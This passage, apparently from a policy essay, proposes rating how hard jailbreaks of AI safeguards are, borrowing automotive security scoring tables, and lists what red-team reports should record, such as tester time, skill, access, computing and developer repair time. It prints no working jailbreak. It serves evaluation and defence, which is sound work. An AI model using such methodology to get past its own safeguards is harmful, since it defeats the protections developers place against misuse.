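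By the same logic, a jailbreak that someone must use for a month is impractical if the developer reliably finds and fixes such weaknesses within days. Evaluators would need to know how long the developer takes to notice a jailbreak and then to fix it. They could find out by using an unreported jailbreak until the developer stops them.

Repairs and new model versions also make the score outdated. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) says that full Common Criteria certification may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing. It recommends SESIP, a certification method that can focus on a well-defined AI component in one evaluated configuration. The evaluation would also cover the mechanisms for updating and retraining the model, which may change less often than the model.

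A developer could also rerun all known jailbreaks automatically after every change. This would catch old weaknesses that return, but it might miss new ones that the change creates, because finding those takes a new search. A score should therefore list the exact version tested and expire after a major change.

### What a test report would have to record

Published tests of AI safeguards leave out much of what an evaluator would need. To make scoring possible, a report would have to include:

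- **The target:** the date, the model version and its settings, and which safeguards were active.
- **The goal:** the harmful tasks, how good the answers had to be, and the success rate for each request.
- **Time:** each tester's hours, including those spent on ideas that failed, and the calendar time from start to finish.
- **Skill:** each tester's subject knowledge and jailbreaking experience, rated separately, and any methods or tools from earlier tests.
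- **Inside information:** what the developer told or showed the testers, and how closely it guards that information.
- **Access:** the number of requests and accounts, when each ban came, and whether the developer had switched bans off for the test.
- **Computing:** which AI agents the testers used, how many ran at once, and the total computing time and cost.
- **Repetition:** how long a second person needed to repeat the jailbreak from written instructions, and how skilled that person was.
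- **Repair:** how long the developer took to notice the jailbreak and fix it, and whether the fix survived another attempt.
- **Scoring:** the table used, the reason for each value, and the highest and lowest totals the evaluators consider defensible.

Naming the table matters because published versions assign different points. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while *Automotive Hardware Attacks* gives 17. This 7-point difference is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring pass marks in the general table.

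Some of this information, especially the written instructions for the jailbreak, would help attackers. FAR.AI removed such details from its public report and offers the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. Testers who score attacks could similarly publish the points and the reasons for them, and share the jailbreak only with people who need to check the result.
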